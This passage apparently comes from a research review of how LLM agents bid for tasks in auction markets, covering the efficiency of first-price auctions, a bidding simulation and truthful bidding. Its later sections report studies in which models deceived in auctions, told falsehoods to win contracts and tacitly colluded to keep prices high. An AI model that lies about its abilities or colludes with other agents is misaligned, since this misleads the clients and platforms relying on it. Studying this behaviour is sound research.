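Shading can also send a task to the wrong agent. An agent that values a task at 10 may bid 6 and lose to one that values it at 8 and bids 7. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, calculate how bad this can get. In the worst case, a first-price auction achieves 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. If at least two bidders always value the task at a share α or more of the average best value, the guarantee rises to

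(1 − 1/e) + α/e,

which is about 82% when α is one half. In simulations with strategic bidders, the losses were often much smaller than the worst case. However, all of these figures are averages over many prompts, and Trivedi and colleagues point out that on unusual prompts only one model may do well. If two models come within 10% of the average best value on nine prompts in ten, but not on the tenth, their formula guarantees no more than the original 63%. With four such models it guarantees about 74%.

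### Agents that became choosier

In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 GPT-4 agents bidding for household tasks, with five tasks from a pool of 100 offered in each of 50 rounds. The agents bid on 92% of the tasks in the first round and on 55% by round 40, while the success rate rose from 80% to 94%. Qi and colleagues describe this as a learned strategy of avoiding tasks for which agents were overloaded or underqualified.

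A fixed formula made the decision, however. An agent bid whenever

(chance of getting the task × reward) − β × workload − γ × skill mismatch

was above zero. Reputations, skill scores and workloads changed from round to round, and the bids changed with them. No language model decided that a task was too hard, and a simulator determined whether each task succeeded.

The system assigned all 250 tasks, so there is little sign of cherry-picking. The evidence for specialisation is also weak. A measure of how evenly each agent's skills were spread averaged 2.31 bits at the start and 2.315 at the end, so the agents remained generalists. Qi and colleagues point out that four agents ended up with the same strongest skill and three shared another, but with 20 agents and ten skills, chance alone would usually produce a group of four or more.

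The formula could even discourage agents that are well suited to a task. As written, it counts every difference between the agent's skills and the task's requirements, including skills the agent has but doesn't need. For a task that needs three of the ten skills, an agent with all ten has a mismatch of 7, while an agent with none has a mismatch of 3. Qi and colleagues argue that agents have no reason to overstate their abilities, but no agent in the simulation tried to overstate them.

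### Which systems faced strategic bidders

| System | Who produces the bid | Winner's stake | Misreporting | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALE | Language model writes a plan, and a formula scores it | None | Possible, but agents had no reason to | Always assigned |
| Agora | Language model states its confidence, and the platform computes the bid | None | Possible, but agents had no reason to | Always assigned, sometimes to a weaker model |
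| IEMAS | Platform predicts cost and quality | Not fully specified | By scripted bidders only | Dropped if predicted cost exceeds value |
| Sequential auctions | Small network trained on profit | Resale price or reward, minus bid and cost | Under the first-price rule only | At risk if only one agent can do a step |
| Simulation by Qi and colleagues | Fixed formula | Reward and reputation | Not tested | All assigned |

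Of these five systems, only the sequential auctions had bidders that searched for a more profitable bid. SALE and Agora route work among cooperative models, so their good results give no reason to expect the same from self-interested agents. The profit-seeking bidders had no preferences among tasks apart from profit, so nobody has tested any of these systems on an agent that would give up profit to avoid a task.

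### How language models bid for themselves

Unlike AI-Work, none of these five systems let a language model name its own price. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested whether models bid their true value when the auction rules make that the best strategy. They designed the test for A2A, a standard that lets agents from different developers send each other messages and delegate tasks. Three bidders, with private values such as 40, 65 and 90, competed in a second-price auction for one item. Two Llama models each played 30 auctions, and the bidder with the highest value won every time. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner always bid exactly 90. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid exactly 90 only once, and the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

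The smaller model's 3.3% rate of truthful bids overstates how badly it bid. Its bids averaged only about one unit below its value of 90, which looks more like imprecision than strategy. If the others bid honestly, any bid above 65 wins and pays 65, so the model lost nothing by missing 90. Still, the result shows that a truthful auction rule doesn't by itself make a model bid its exact value.

Another experiment was closer to task self-selection. Three agents with private costs had six rounds to agree on exactly the same division of five tasks among themselves, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. Because agreement was so rare and a programming mistake gave every condition the same instructions, the experiment can't show whether agents try to leave the costly tasks to others.

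*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) is more encouraging. It concludes that rules for pairing participants by their stated preferences, without prices, work as intended more consistently with language models than with people. It also recommends publishing explanations of a rule, because models may draw on them when they decide. If so, models may be most honest under well-known rules, and a designer who invents a new auction should test it first.

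Models seem much less honest when they can gain from lying. In the art auctions of *Do Language Models Deceive?*, models used deceptive tactics, such as pretending not to be interested, in 44% of competitive interactions without being told to deceive. The models themselves classified these tactics, and their private reasoning differed from their public statements. This result is experimental, but the models were buying art, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that bid for work.

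In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two agents compete for contracts. Each agent had a private profile of its abilities, costs and limits, and tried to persuade a client to hire it. The client was another language model that saw only what the agents claimed. In a single round of proposals, six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions without being told to deceive. When Qwen3-Max had permission to deceive and could revise its strategy after one session, its win rate rose from 12% to 56%.

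The winner never had to do the work, so it faced no penalty for a false claim. The rule that Porter and colleagues proposed would have penalized an agent that overstated its chance of success and then failed. These agents lied to get contracts, and no experiment here tests whether they would lie as readily to avoid one.

Agents can also hold out for more pay without lying. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, models bid in repeated Dutch auctions, where each bidder decides when to accept the platform's posted payout. They coordinated without communicating and kept prices above the competitive level when there were few bidders, but not when there were many. If only two or three agents can do a hard task, its auction will have few bidders even in a large market.
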